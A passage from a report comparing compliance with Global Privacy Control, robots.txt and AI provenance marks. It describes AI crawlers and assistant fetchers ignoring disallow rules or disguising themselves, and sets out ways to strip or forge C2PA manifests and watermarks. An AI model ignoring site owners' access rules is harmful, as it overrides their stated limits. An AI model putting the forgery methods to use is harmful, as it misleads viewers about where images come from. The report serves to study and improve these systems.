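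webXray's 55% failure rate and the 45% compliance rate that Hausladen and colleagues found add up to 100% only by coincidence. webXray counted cookies on every site it scanned, whereas Hausladen and colleagues counted opt-outs only on sites where they could be checked.

### Fines, and a duty for browsers

California announced its first GPC penalty in August 2022, the same month as the 12% measurement. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million over allegations that included ignoring the signal. The next example CalPrivacy lists came almost three years later, in July 2025, when the health website Healthline settled for $1.55 million. In September 2025 the retailer Tractor Supply agreed to pay $1.35 million (Leung 2026, *CCPA and CPRA Enforcement in 2025*). Disney's $2.75 million followed in February 2026. The state said Disney had not applied people's opt-outs to all the devices and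 streaming services connected to their accounts. CalPrivacy also lists a March 2026 case against PlayOn Sports. That same month, Ford was fined $375,703, mainly for making opting out needlessly difficult, and had to check that its website honored GPC.

The four penalties from Sephora to Disney total $6.85 million over three and a half years. webXray estimated the possible liability of the sites it had audited at $5.8 billion. Even if that estimate is several times too high, an ordinary website has had little reason to fear a fine. This may be why compliance stalled, though the bugs suggest it is not the only reason.

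Regulators have other tools besides fines. In September 2025 California, Colorado and Connecticut began a joint investigation and wrote to businesses that appeared to be ignoring GPC. Earlier investigations of this kind produced dozens to hundreds of letters and often led to formal cases, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit in *Joint State Action Raises Stakes for Global Privacy Control Compliance*. Since January 2026 California has also required websites to confirm to users that they have honored the signal. Grigsby (2026) complains in *GPC Opt Out* that many sites do this with banners so confusing that the confusion might be deliberate.

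Most people still can't send the signal without installing something. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo have it built in, but Chrome and Microsoft Edge have never supported it. Apple added GPC to a test version of Safari in 2026 and removed it in August. The California Opt Me Out Act, passed in 2025 (CalPrivacy, *Annual Report 2025*), will require browsers to offer an opt-out signal from January 1, 2027.

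The act requires browsers to offer a setting that users can configure, but not to turn it on by default. In the survey by Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues, 94% of participants said they would turn GPC on, but people often say they will change a setting and then don't. If a large share of Chrome users turned it on, honoring GPC would cost advertisers far more than it does now, and compliance might be harder to get.

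### What carries over to provenance marks

The recipient of a DNT or GPC signal decides whether it has any effect, and the same is true of provenance marks. The compliance figures for GPC are sobering because a browser sends the signal with every request, so a site almost always receives it. By contrast, a manifest has to survive editing, uploading and transcoding before a platform can act on it. Recording a GPC opt-out is also only the first step, because the opt-out must then be passed on to advertisers, and far fewer of them receive it. Marks could fail in the same way if a platform reads a manifest at upload but doesn't pass the result to the part of the app that shows the AI label.

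Defaults matter for marks too, because a generator that marks every image will mark far more of them than one that makes marking optional. Fielding's objection to Microsoft's default doesn't apply here, though. DNT was supposed to express a person's wish, so switching it on for everyone made it less believable. A mark stating that an AI model made a picture is true whether or not the user chose to add it.

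GPC also gives some idea of how fast a law might work. Four years after the attorney general confirmed that GPC was binding, just under half of the sites with a privacy string recorded an opt-out in it. Rules for marks may take hold faster, because a handful of large platforms carry much of what people share, while GPC depends on thousands of separate websites. Hausladen and colleagues advise regulators to concentrate on big publishers for much the same reason. A regulator could also check a platform fairly easily by uploading a marked picture and looking for the label. To check whether an advertiser has stopped using someone's data, Hausladen and colleagues suggest putting products in a shopping cart with GPC on and watching whether they appear in ads elsewhere.

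The biggest difference from AI labels is that honoring DNT meant giving up income directly, and honoring GPC still does. An AI label might make some people scroll past a post, or annoy the person who uploaded it, but the platform can still show an ad next to the post. The cost is smaller and much less certain, so platforms should have less reason to resist. But as with photo metadata, they may not have much reason to make an effort either.

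## How far crawlers obey robots.txt

Since 1994, website owners have been able to ask crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages and copy them, to leave certain pages alone. They list those pages in a text file called robots.txt at the top level of their site. The file is a preference signal, like Do Not Track, and cannot stop a crawler from taking a page. But it had a better start than Do Not Track because search engines had good reasons to respect it.

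A crawler sends a name, called its user agent, with every request, such as Googlebot for Google's search crawler or GPTBot for the OpenAI crawler that collects training data. A well-behaved crawler first downloads robots.txt and looks for rules under its own name, or under an asterisk, which covers all crawlers not named in the file. The line "Disallow: /" disallows crawling of the whole site, and "Disallow: /secret/" disallows crawling of one directory. Some sites add a crawl delay, which specifies how long crawlers should wait between requests. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) explains that the file began as an informal practice and became a formal standard only in 2022. Compliance with the standard is voluntary.

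The arrangement benefited both sides because search engines needed pages to list and websites needed readers, who had to click through to see more than a short title. Cloudflare's *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* (2025) describes this exchange as the reason publishers welcomed search crawlers. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains and sells bot blocking. A search engine that ignored robots.txt risked losing access, since a site could recognize its crawler and refuse its requests. Sites treated crawlers differently by name. In *Determining Bias to Search Engines from Robots.txt* (2007), Sun, Zhuang and colleagues worried that websites' preference for a few popular engines would help those engines dominate the web.

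AI companies send far fewer readers back. In July 2025 Anthropic's crawlers took 38,000 pages for every visitor Anthropic sent to a site, down from 286,000 in January, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*. Site owners reacted quickly. Calvano found no sites with a rule for GPTBot in August 2023 and 578,000 by that November. But publishers rarely disallow Googlebot, probably because it still brings them readers, as Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage* points out.

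### Two tests of compliance

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University studied 130 bots that identified themselves when visiting 36 websites over 40 days. They tested three kinds of rule and scored compliance on a scale where 1 is perfect. Compliance was 0.618 for a crawl delay, 0.314 for a rule that limited bots to one part of a site, and 0.261 for a rule that closed the whole site.

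The order makes sense, because a bot that slows down can still collect all the content it would otherwise collect, unlike one that stays out. Some of the difference may be accidental, since a bot that visits infrequently will satisfy a crawl delay without reading robots.txt. Compliance also varied by type of bot, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (*Somesite I Used To Crawl*, 2025) studied only AI crawlers and got a more encouraging result. They built two small websites with text, images and links. One site's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers with an asterisk, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. They linked to both sites from pages they controlled and waited from September 2024 to March 2025.

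Of the nine AI crawlers that visited, seven obeyed robots.txt. They were those of Amazon, Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl (which supplies web data that AI companies train on), and two from OpenAI, GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. ByteDance's Bytespider downloaded robots.txt and then ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which opens pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, visited once without reading the file, and the researchers could not determine why.

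In November 2024 the researchers also asked AI assistants to open the test pages. ChatGPT's and Meta's built-in assistants read robots.txt and stayed out. The researchers then tried apps from ChatGPT's app store, which often fetch pages through crawlers run by other companies. Of the 23 such crawlers they found, only one obeyed robots.txt. Twenty never downloaded the file, one usually skipped it, and one fetched it incorrectly because of a bug.

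The two studies conflict less than their headline numbers appear to. The seven crawlers that obeyed robots.txt in Liu and colleagues' study mostly belong to large companies with reputations to protect, while Kim and colleagues counted bots of every kind. Liu and colleagues' test sites also held nothing valuable, so a crawler lost little by obeying. The results for AI search crawlers are harder to reconcile, because the ones that visited Liu and colleagues' sites obeyed. Nine crawlers on two sites are too few to settle the question.

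Crawlers can obey robots.txt only where a site has set rules, and many people who want to block AI crawlers never set any. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists, of whom 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, 75% wanted to disallow AI crawlers. The website builder Squarespace offers a single button for this, but only 49 of the 293 artists' sites the researchers found there (17%) had switched it on. Larger publishers block AI crawlers more often. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that 38.1% of the sites it monitors disallow GPTBot.

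### What TollBit's percentages measure

The most widely quoted compliance figures come from TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers and sells them a paywall that charges bots for access. TollBit profits if publishers believe that robots.txt doesn't work. Its reports are still useful because they cover real publishers over nearly two years, but the percentages are easy to misread.

TollBit's *State of the Bots* for the last quarter of 2024 reports 294,102,061 scrapes, or page fetches, by AI bots. Of these, 9,713,100 (3.3%) were of pages that the site had disallowed for that bot. The total includes scrapes of pages that were open to everyone.

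TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) for the next quarter describes the rise to 12.9% as a change in "the share of bots ignoring these files", which is different from the share of requests. TollBit's report for the second quarter of 2025 correctly gives its 13.26% as a share of requests. For the end of that year, Digiday's *AI licensing deals, protection measures aren’t slowing web scraping* reports that 30% of all AI scrapes bypassed robots.txt, while TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* says that bots ignored it "around 30% of the time". Digiday's version matches TollBit's earlier method.

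| Period | Share that bypassed robots.txt | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 3.3% | All AI bot scrapes |
| Q1 2025 | 12.9% | Apparently all AI bot scrapes |
| Q2 2025 | 13.26% | All AI bot requests |
| Q4 2025 | 30% | All AI bot scrapes |
| First half of 2026 | About 15% | Identified page-fetching agents, European sites only |

TechRadar's wording would require a count of how often bots obeyed robots.txt. Site logs can't provide that count, because a bot that respects a disallow line never requests the page, which leaves nothing to log. TollBit's share can therefore rise even if bots behave exactly as before.

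Suppose AI bots set out to fetch 1,000 pages and ignore one disallow line in five. If publishers disallow 100 of the pages, the bots make 900 permitted requests and 20 forbidden ones, so the bypass share is about 2%. If publishers disallow 700, the bots make 300 permitted requests and 140 forbidden ones, so the share is about 32%.

This effect probably explains only part of the rise. According to TollBit, most publishers had already changed their rules for the best-known bots before 2025. Forbidden scrapes also rose to over 26 million in March 2025, about eight times the monthly average of the previous quarter. TollBit's network may have grown, but on sites it was already monitoring, AI traffic rose by only 87% in the first quarter of 2025. Bots probably did ignore robots.txt more often, but how much more is unclear.

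The 15% for 2026 covers only bots that fetch pages for users, and only European sites, so it does not show that compliance recovered. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* describes it as a share of the bots, not of their requests. Only 456 of the 3,906 publishers in TollBit's 2026 data were European, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. TollBit found that bots ignored the median European site's rules nearly three times as often as the median North American site's, so a worldwide figure might have been lower.

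TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the bot's operator never promised to obey robots.txt. Some bypasses may be due to delays, since AI companies say their crawlers need 24 to 72 hours to register a change in the file. A bot can also look obedient only because few sites disallow it, as PPC Land (2026) points out. In the first half of 2026, only 9% of European sites disallowed Claude-User, Anthropic's page fetcher.

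### Disguised crawlers

All these figures depend on bots identifying themselves truthfully. A declared crawler sends a recognizable user agent, and some companies also publish the internet addresses their crawlers use, so a site can check that a visit labeled GPTBot really comes from OpenAI. A disguised crawler sends the user agent of an ordinary browser such as Chrome, often through home internet connections, so its visits look like a person's. Bots can also use a trusted crawler's name, which makes the real crawler appear less compliant than it is.

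TollBit estimated that hidden bots scraped an average site 1.89 million times in the last quarter of 2024, against 2.06 million times for declared AI bots. It can't say how many of the hidden bots worked for AI companies, but it has more specific evidence about Perplexity, an AI search service. In the second half of 2024, Perplexity's declared crawler scraped one site 545 times, but Perplexity sent that site 10,382 visitors. At the average rate for AI services, 545 scrapes would have produced about two visitors. TollBit concludes that other bots were fetching the pages under different names. Reusing stored copies could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

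In a more direct test, Cloudflare tried to keep an AI service's crawlers off a test site, but found that the service could still answer questions about it. Cloudflare traced this to crawling from undisclosed addresses and user agents.

Many disguised crawlers belong to specialist firms that fetch pages for others. TollBit has counted nearly 40 of these firms. Its *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) describes how the company bought top-tier subscriptions from several of them and pointed their scrapers at its own server. None of the scrapers downloaded robots.txt first, and all presented themselves as current versions of Chrome. One sent requests from at least ten addresses within a single second. The most advanced services charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, so some customers evidently value the pages enough to pay for disguised crawling.

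TollBit and Cloudflare both sell protection against such bots, but cultural institutions with online collections report similar problems. Institutions told New York University's Engelberg Center that some bots identify themselves while others hide their source, and that robots.txt doesn't effectively prevent bots from overwhelming a collection.

### Pages fetched for a user

AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt covers a page that an assistant opens because a person asked a question. OpenAI says in its documentation that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, since the user initiates the visit. Perplexity takes the same position on its fetcher. Google added a user-triggered agent to its official list in March 2026 and says such agents generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect robots.txt.

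OpenAI's argument is somewhat persuasive. Web browsers don't check robots.txt, and Liu and colleagues note that the standard doesn't clearly cover visits that a user triggers. If someone may open a page in Chrome, it seems odd to stop them from asking an assistant to open it.

An assistant fetching a page for a user differs somewhat from the user visiting it. No person sees the publisher's advertisements, and the assistant may summarize the page so well that the user never visits. The assistant's company may also reuse the page it fetched. TollBit tested this in 2025 with a web page that displayed a new code every second. ChatGPT kept giving the same code for about 30 minutes, even to different accounts, so a fetch for one person also served others. Claude was still returning its first copy of the page after 16 days.

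OpenAI's position has also changed. ChatGPT's assistant obeyed robots.txt when Liu and colleagues tested it in November 2024. PPC Land reports that OpenAI removed the promise of compliance for ChatGPT-User from its documentation on December 9, 2025. According to Digiday, 42% of ChatGPT-User's scrapes that quarter were of content on sites that had explicitly disallowed it, and most of the quarter had passed before the promise was removed. Nothing obliged OpenAI to keep the old policy, so it could change it by editing a web page.

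### Blocking and payment

Publishers who no longer trust robots.txt can set their servers to refuse requests from bots they recognize. The server returns an error, usually code 403 ("forbidden"), or code 402 ("payment required") with a price. Liu and colleagues estimated that in October 2024 at least 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two user agents belonging to Anthropic. Only 35 of those 1,433 sites also named them in robots.txt. By mid-2025, TollBit had measured a 336% increase over one year in the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI bots.

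Google and Apple each use one crawler both for search and for gathering AI training data, so a site can't block only the training use. If it blocks Googlebot, it disappears from Google Search. To stay in search but opt out of training, it has to disallow "Google-Extended" in robots.txt. No crawler uses that name, so there is nothing to block, and even a site with good blocking tools depends on Google to obey the file.

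Cloudflare is now trying to force companies to separate crawling for search from crawling for AI training. Since September 15, 2026, it has blocked training crawlers and user-triggered agents by default on ad-supported pages of domains new to its network, while still allowing search crawlers. It applies the strictest relevant rule to crawlers that collect data for both search and training, so customers who choose to block training also block Googlebot unless they opt out. Cloudflare has also moved from charging AI companies for each crawl toward paying publishers when an AI answer uses their content.

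News publishers that disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to Rutgers and Wharton research cited by PPC Land. Blocking also works best against bots that identify themselves. When TollBit ran commercial scrapers against 30 publishers' sites, some retrieved full paywalled articles. The scrapers failed completely in only three cases, where the publisher's server withheld the text from non-subscribers instead of sending it and hiding it in the browser.

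### The file's legal weight

Article 4 of the European Union's Copyright Directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining without permission, unless the copyright owner has reserved their rights in a machine-readable way. Publishers use robots.txt to do this, according to Thunderbit (2026), a software vendor. A disallow line can therefore mean that a company needs a licence for copying that would otherwise be lawful without one, much as California law made the GPC header a binding opt-out.

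Robots.txt fits awkwardly with copyright because it applies to a website, while copyright applies to a work. If an artist disallows AI crawlers on her site and a fan reposts her picture elsewhere, the other site's robots.txt applies to the copy. She also has to find out that a company used the picture, which is difficult if a disguised crawler took it.

Other legal efforts target crawlers that hide their identity. Reddit sued Perplexity and three scraping and proxy companies in October 2025. One of them, SerpApi, collected Reddit's content from Google's search results, so it never encountered Reddit's own robots.txt. Google sued SerpApi that December for circumventing its security measures. New York's legislature has passed a Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, though the governor had not yet signed it in early August 2026. TollBit (2026) also describes a federal bill aimed at stealth bots.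 A law that made bots identify themselves would let sites block those that ignore robots.txt, though it would not oblige bots to obey the file.

### Platforms compared with crawlers

Companies are likely to treat provenance marks as selectively as crawlers treat robots.txt. A platform might readily add a small AI label but resist re-signing every copy it makes, just as bots obeyed crawl delays more often than bans on crawling. As with crawlers, those whom nobody can identify are the least likely to cooperate, because an anonymous user risks very little by removing a mark before posting a fake. A large AI company that stops marking its images risks its reputation.

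The low compliance rates for strict disallow rules are probably too pessimistic a guide to how platforms will treat marks on AI-generated content. A crawler that obeys robots.txt gives up a page its operator wants, whereas a platform that reads a mark keeps the picture and only has to tell viewers what the mark says. Platforms also can't disguise themselves the way crawlers do.

If crawlers ignore robots.txt, website owners can still refuse to send them pages, but viewers have no similar fallback when a platform ignores the mark on an AI-generated picture and shows it without a label.

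## What theory says a mark can and cannot guarantee

Some provenance marks are easy to remove and others can mislead, so even a platform that wanted to act on every mark would face limits. These limits come from how signatures and watermarks work.

### What a signature leaves open

A signature exposes changes to a manifest, but if someone deletes the whole manifest, checking software has nothing to compare. C2PA acknowledges in its *Security Considerations* that the standard offers no protection against "complete removal". IPTC (2026) calls the metadata "removable by design" in its advice to news organisations, since many tools remove it for legitimate reasons.

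A missing manifest therefore proves nothing about a file's origin. The file may be an AI image whose manifest a platform stripped, a photograph from a camera that doesn't sign its pictures, or a fake whose maker deleted the manifest. IPTC hopes that a missing manifest will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy.

For now, a missing manifest could easily be a sign that a picture is a photograph, because few cameras write manifests. Suppose 720 of every 1,000 AI images reach a platform with a manifest, but only 50 of every 1,000 photographs do. In an equal mix of 2,000 pictures, 1,230 would have no manifest, and 950 of those would be photographs. A viewer who took a missing manifest as a sign of AI would be wrong 77% of the time. A careful forger's picture would still be among the 280 AI images without a manifest.

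IPTC's hope could come true only if nearly every genuine photograph kept its manifest until it reached the viewer. Until then, people without the right tools would fall under suspicion. Young and colleagues mention bystanders who record human rights abuses as an example. Some people may also avoid manifests on purpose. The World Privacy Forum points out that not all creators want to be identified, although a C2PA manifest doesn't have to name anyone.

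An intact manifest can mislead too. C2PA gives the example of someone photographing a picture on a high-definition television. The camera correctly signs what came through its lens, but a viewer may mistake the scene on the screen for a real event.

### The formal analysis of C2PA

C2PA acknowledges those limits. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues argue in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) that the standard also fails to deliver what it promises. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. One is from the US National Security Agency, and another, Neal Krawetz, had been publishing criticism of C2PA since at least 2024.

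The researchers examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators (programs that check manifests) and the conformance programme. They also carried out what they describe as the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA. They modelled the protocol's messages mathematically and used a program called CPSA to work out what an attacker could do without the honest parties noticing.

They found only two security goals that C2PA itself claims, and added three that they think any such system needs.

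| Goal | What it requires | Claimed by C2PA | A problem the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect tampering with the manifest | Yes | Validators may accept a compromised certificate |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the file outside the "exclusion range" | Yes | The same |
| Time-stamp agreement | The signing device and the validator agree on the time-stamp | No | An attacker can replace the time-stamp |
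| Validator consistency | Validators with the same version and trust lists agree | No | Approved tools contradict each other |
| Strong file integrity | Validators detect any change to the file | No | Changes in the exclusion range go unnoticed |

The exclusion range is the part of the file that the hash skips. It must include the manifest's own bytes, but C2PA lets a signer exclude other data too, partly so that someone can later delete private details. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put the GPS position in the exclusion range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the position in a signed photograph, and an approved validator displayed the false location without a warning. They recommend protecting the whole file and using additional signatures to allow for deletions.

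A dishonest signer can abuse the exclusion range more seriously. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) presents a photograph of a lottery ticket that shows the winning numbers, with a trusted time-stamp from hours before the draw. Buchanan edited the picture after the draw and found no checking tool that reported anything unusual. Buchanan suggests that C2PA list exactly which parts of each format a signer may exclude, and require validators to enforce the list. A complete ban on exclusions wouldn't work, because in some formats, such as PNG, inserting the manifest changes a checksum elsewhere in the file.

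If someone steals or misuses a signing key, the certificate authority can revoke its certificate, but C2PA doesn't require validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked. It made the check optional to protect privacy, and permits it only through a live query about the specific certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloadable lists of revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids, would protect privacy better. A validator can check such a list without revealing which certificate it is looking up.

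Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI image, and in November 2025 Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked.

The researchers conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five goals. They call it a promising idea that nobody should yet rely on for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

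C2PA does not appear to have answered this paper directly. The closest thing to a reply is its September 2025 response to earlier critics. In it, C2PA argues that certificates of this type have worked for more than 30 years, including on secure websites and in signed PDFs. It also argues that a badly built product is different from a bad specification. Its conformance programme is supposed to catch badly built products.

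Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is sound. They criticise how C2PA combined the components, and its conformance programme, which relies largely on companies' own reports and never examines source code. C2PA's reply is weakest on validators, because it describes security requirements in detail only for products that create manifests.

The two sides also differ over manifests that expire. C2PA points out that a signer can keep a manifest usable by adding a time-stamp while the certificate is still valid, but someone has to remember to do this. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

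The verdict that C2PA fails even its two claimed goals depends heavily on compromised certificates. C2PA's threat model assumes that attackers don't have the signing keys, and someone without an accepted key can't rewrite a manifest unnoticed. Attackers can exploit the other problems, with time-stamps and excluded bytes, without a stolen key. These problems seem fixable, and version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. Version 2.4, from April 2026, did not address any of their concerns.

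### How much damage a detector should tolerate

A hash check requires an exact match, but a watermark detector has to accept marks that are partly damaged, so its designer must decide how much damage to allow.

Suppose that a watermark consists of 32 bits, each a 0 or a 1. The detector reads 32 bits from a picture and compares them with the pattern it expects. In an unmarked picture each bit matches by luck half the time, so about 16 match. If the detector accepts any picture with at least 28 matches, the chance of a false alarm is the number of patterns with at most four wrong bits, divided by the number of all possible patterns:

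(35,960 + 4,960 + 496 + 32 + 1) / 2³² = 41,449 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 1 in 100,000

Now take a marked picture that someone has compressed. If each bit survives independently with probability *s*, the chance that the detector still finds the mark is the sum, for *k* from 28 to 32, of

C(32, *k*) × *s*ᵏ × (1 − *s*)³²⁻ᵏ

where C(32, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* bits survive. With *s* = 0.95 the detector finds the mark about 98% of the time. With *s* = 0.85 it finds only about 46%, even though an average of 27 of the 32 bits are still correct.

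| Matches required | False alarms in unmarked files | Marks found, *s* = 0.95 | Marks found, *s* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 32 | About 1 in 290 | Over 99.9% | 96% |
| 28 of 32 | About 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 46% |
| 32 of 32 | About 1 in 4.3 billion | 19% | 0.6% |

A detector that requires a perfect match raises almost no false alarms but misses four out of five marks even in the milder case. One that accepts 24 matches catches most of the damaged marks but would raise too many false alarms to be useful on a large platform. Even with only one false alarm per 100,000 images, a detector would wrongly flag roughly 1,900 pictures a day if users uploaded 136,000 unmarked images a minute, the figure Aldred gave for Facebook.

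A longer mark makes the choice of threshold much easier. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) used a 256-bit watermark from Meta and accepted a match of 75%, or 192 bits. By the same arithmetic, an unmarked file would pass less than once in a quadrillion times, and a mark whose bits each survived with probability 0.85 would almost never be missed. But to fit a longer mark into the same picture, the encoder must either change the picture more or make each bit fainter, and fainter bits are easier to damage.

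The arithmetic also assumes that each bit survives or fails independently of the others. Cropping or repainting part of a picture can destroy many bits at once, so an average survival rate may be a poor guide to what happens to a particular file. If *s* falls to 0.5, which is what someone removing a watermark is trying to achieve, each bit is as likely to be wrong as right. The detector then can't distinguish the marked picture from an unmarked one, whatever the mark's length or the threshold.

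### An impossibility result

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without making the content noticeably worse.

1. The attacker can judge whether an altered version is still a good response to the original prompt.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that often enough preserve the quality, and a reasonable number of such changes can lead from one good response to practically any other.

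The proof describes an attacker who keeps making small changes to a marked response and undoes any that lower its quality. After enough rounds, the result is close to a random pick from all the good responses to that prompt and has almost no connection to the marked original. A detector with a low false-alarm rate has to find no mark in nearly all of those responses, so it almost certainly finds none in the attacker's result.

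The attacker doesn't need the secret key, a copy of the detector, or even the name of the watermarking method. Better watermark design can't avoid the result while the two assumptions hold. The proof relies on a low false-alarm rate, which a watermark needs to be useful. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to meet as AI models improve.

Laboratory tests are needed to measure how much work removal takes in practice, because the theorem doesn't establish this. It requires the number of changes to be manageable in the mathematical sense, which could still mean a great many rounds, each with its own quality check. Attackers may also find methods that take much less work and apply to one particular watermark.

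The final version may also differ greatly from the original. That hardly matters to a student who wants any decent essay on the French Revolution. But a forger who needs to show a particular politician in a particular room can accept far fewer versions. This makes the second assumption harder to satisfy, because there may be no series of small, acceptable changes that removes the mark.

The theorem gives no reason to expect a watermark to fail during ordinary uploading, because a platform that shrinks a picture isn't trying to remove the watermark. The theorem does matter for laws that call for permanence, such as California's AI Transparency Act, which requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues say that meeting this standard isn't technically feasible.

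### Who should have the detector

Anyone can safely check a signature, because the public key used for checking can't be used for signing. Most watermarks don't separate checking from marking in this way. The decoder needs the pattern to detect it, and anyone who learns the pattern has much of what they need to erase it or copy it into another picture.

A company can keep the decoder on its own servers and let people upload pictures for checking. This is safer, but an attacker can still gradually learn what the detector responds to by comparing its answers for different versions of a picture. Young and colleagues call these "oracle attacks", after the cryptographers' term "oracle" for any service that answers questions about a secret.

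Viewers still need a detector. Young and colleagues recommend safeguards, such as multiple watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its detector to the public. With two watermarks, for example, the company could let everyone test for one and keep the decoder for the other private. An attacker who defeated the public detector could not tell whether the second watermark was still there.

Other precautions make the detector less useful to honest people. A company could limit how many pictures each person may check, but this would hinder a newsroom with hundreds to check. It could answer only yes or no, but a journalist with a badly compressed picture would want to know how strong the match was. It could license the decoder only to platforms and news organisations, but someone who gets a suspicious picture in a private message would have nowhere to check it.

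California's act requires large AI providers to offer a public tool for detecting their own systems' output. According to Young and colleagues, the tool may check manifests, watermarks or both. A company could therefore avoid oracle attacks by offering only a manifest checker, but that tool would find nothing in a picture whose manifest a platform had removed.

Keeping the detector secret can't make a watermark permanent either, because the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' proof never uses it. But without the detector, a real attacker can't easily tell when the watermark is gone, and may damage the picture more than necessary to feel safe.

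### Marks that contradict each other

A picture can have both a manifest and a watermark, and the two may disagree. Nemecek and colleagues call this an "Integrity Clash" and tried to produce one. They generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, added Meta's watermark, and signed copies with two different manifests. One disclosed that an AI model had created the picture, while the other described it only as a file edited in a photo editor.

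Both manifests passed the cryptographic checks, and the watermark remained readable in every copy. The researchers then submitted one image to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. The site labeled the image AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest and human-edited when it carried the misleading one. The site doesn't check for watermarks, so it couldn't detect that the misleading manifest conflicted with the watermark.

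C2PA requires a source type for newly created content, so an image generator that omitted it would break the rules. The requirement does not apply when the signer presents the picture as an existing file opened for editing. Nemecek and colleagues are therefore only partly right that C2PA allows a signer to leave out the AI origin.

The researchers also signed with a certificate they made themselves, so the manifests were valid but not trusted, and the site warned that it didn't recognise the issuer. They argue that a certificate from an approved editing program would remove the warning. It probably would, but they didn't test it.

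Their remedy is to read both marks and compare them.

| Manifest | AI watermark | What a joint check can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None, or invalid | Not found | Nothing |
| None, or invalid | Found | Probably AI-generated, with no signed history |
| Valid | Not found | Only the manifest's account is available |
| Valid, discloses AI | Found | The marks agree |
| Valid, doesn't disclose AI | Found | The marks contradict each other |

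In a test on 3,500 files, this check sorted every one correctly. The files included 2,000 with contradictory marks, and the researchers had compressed, cropped or simulated a screenshot of 1,500 of these before signing. The perfect score is limited evidence, because the researchers had made all the files themselves and knew exactly which watermark to look for. Still, the result shows that the comparison takes little extra work for anyone who already has both tools. The researchers knew of no service that was making it.

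Nemecek and colleagues assume the watermark is right when they call a file with contradictory marks an "authenticated fake". But they also cite studies showing that attackers can transplant watermarks made with open-source tools, so somebody could put an AI watermark on a real, properly signed photograph. A contradiction is a good reason to look more closely, but it isn't enough to determine which mark is right. If an attacker removes the watermark before signing a misleading manifest, there is no contradiction to find. Nemecek and colleagues consider that case arguably more dangerous.

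Young and colleagues describe a related danger, "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. For example, someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph of a protest could use an AI tool to make a trivial change in one corner, and the tool would correctly mark the result as AI-modified. A platform that reads only the watermark may then label the whole picture as AI, which would mislead viewers even though the watermark is accurate.

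A display that showed the original picture and the region that changed would help here, because viewers could easily see that the edit is unimportant. It would require the fuller record in the manifest.

The opposite attack is harder to counter. An attacker removes the marks from an AI image and signs it with stolen credentials as a camera photograph. To counter it, someone has to discover and report the theft, and validators have to act on the report. Golaszewski and colleagues found C2PA weakest at these steps.

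### Linking the manifest to the watermark

Microsoft's answer to these attacks is to make the two marks depend on each other. The generator signs the manifest on a secure server, stores a copy, and uses the watermark as a soft binding to it. Young and colleagues worked through 60 possible combinations of results from manifest, watermark and fingerprint checks. Only 20 justified high confidence, and those came down to two situations:

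1. The manifest is attached and valid, and its hash matches the file.
2. The watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

The signed hash provides the confidence in both situations, and the watermark only helps the checker find that hash. This makes a copied watermark much less useful to an attacker, because copying it onto a real photograph leads the checker to a manifest for a different picture, and the hashes don't match.

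They also don't match after a platform has compressed the picture. Young and colleagues would count that result as low confidence, and they suggest that checking tools show the public only high-confidence results and leave weaker matches mainly to forensic investigators. This policy would prevent many false labels, but a viewer who saved a picture from social media would often see no result, even if the watermark was intact. To benefit viewers, the platform would have to check the file at upload, before compressing it. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no provenance result until C2PA is more common.

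The method also depends on where the signing happens. Young and colleagues say that a conventional offline camera can't provide high confidence because its owner may be able to tamper with it. They want manufacturers to build in secure enclaves, isolated areas of a chip that protect the key and the signing process. The provenance of photographs from existing cameras would remain less certain than that of AI images signed in a data centre.

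Linking doesn't automatically resolve an Integrity Clash either. In Young and colleagues' procedure, the checker stops once it finds a valid manifest whose hash matches, because it supposedly doesn't need to read the watermark. A misleading manifest from a trusted signer would therefore pass. If the checker also read the watermark, it would find the generator's original manifest, which disclosed the use of AI.

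## Laboratory tests of compression, editing and deliberate removal

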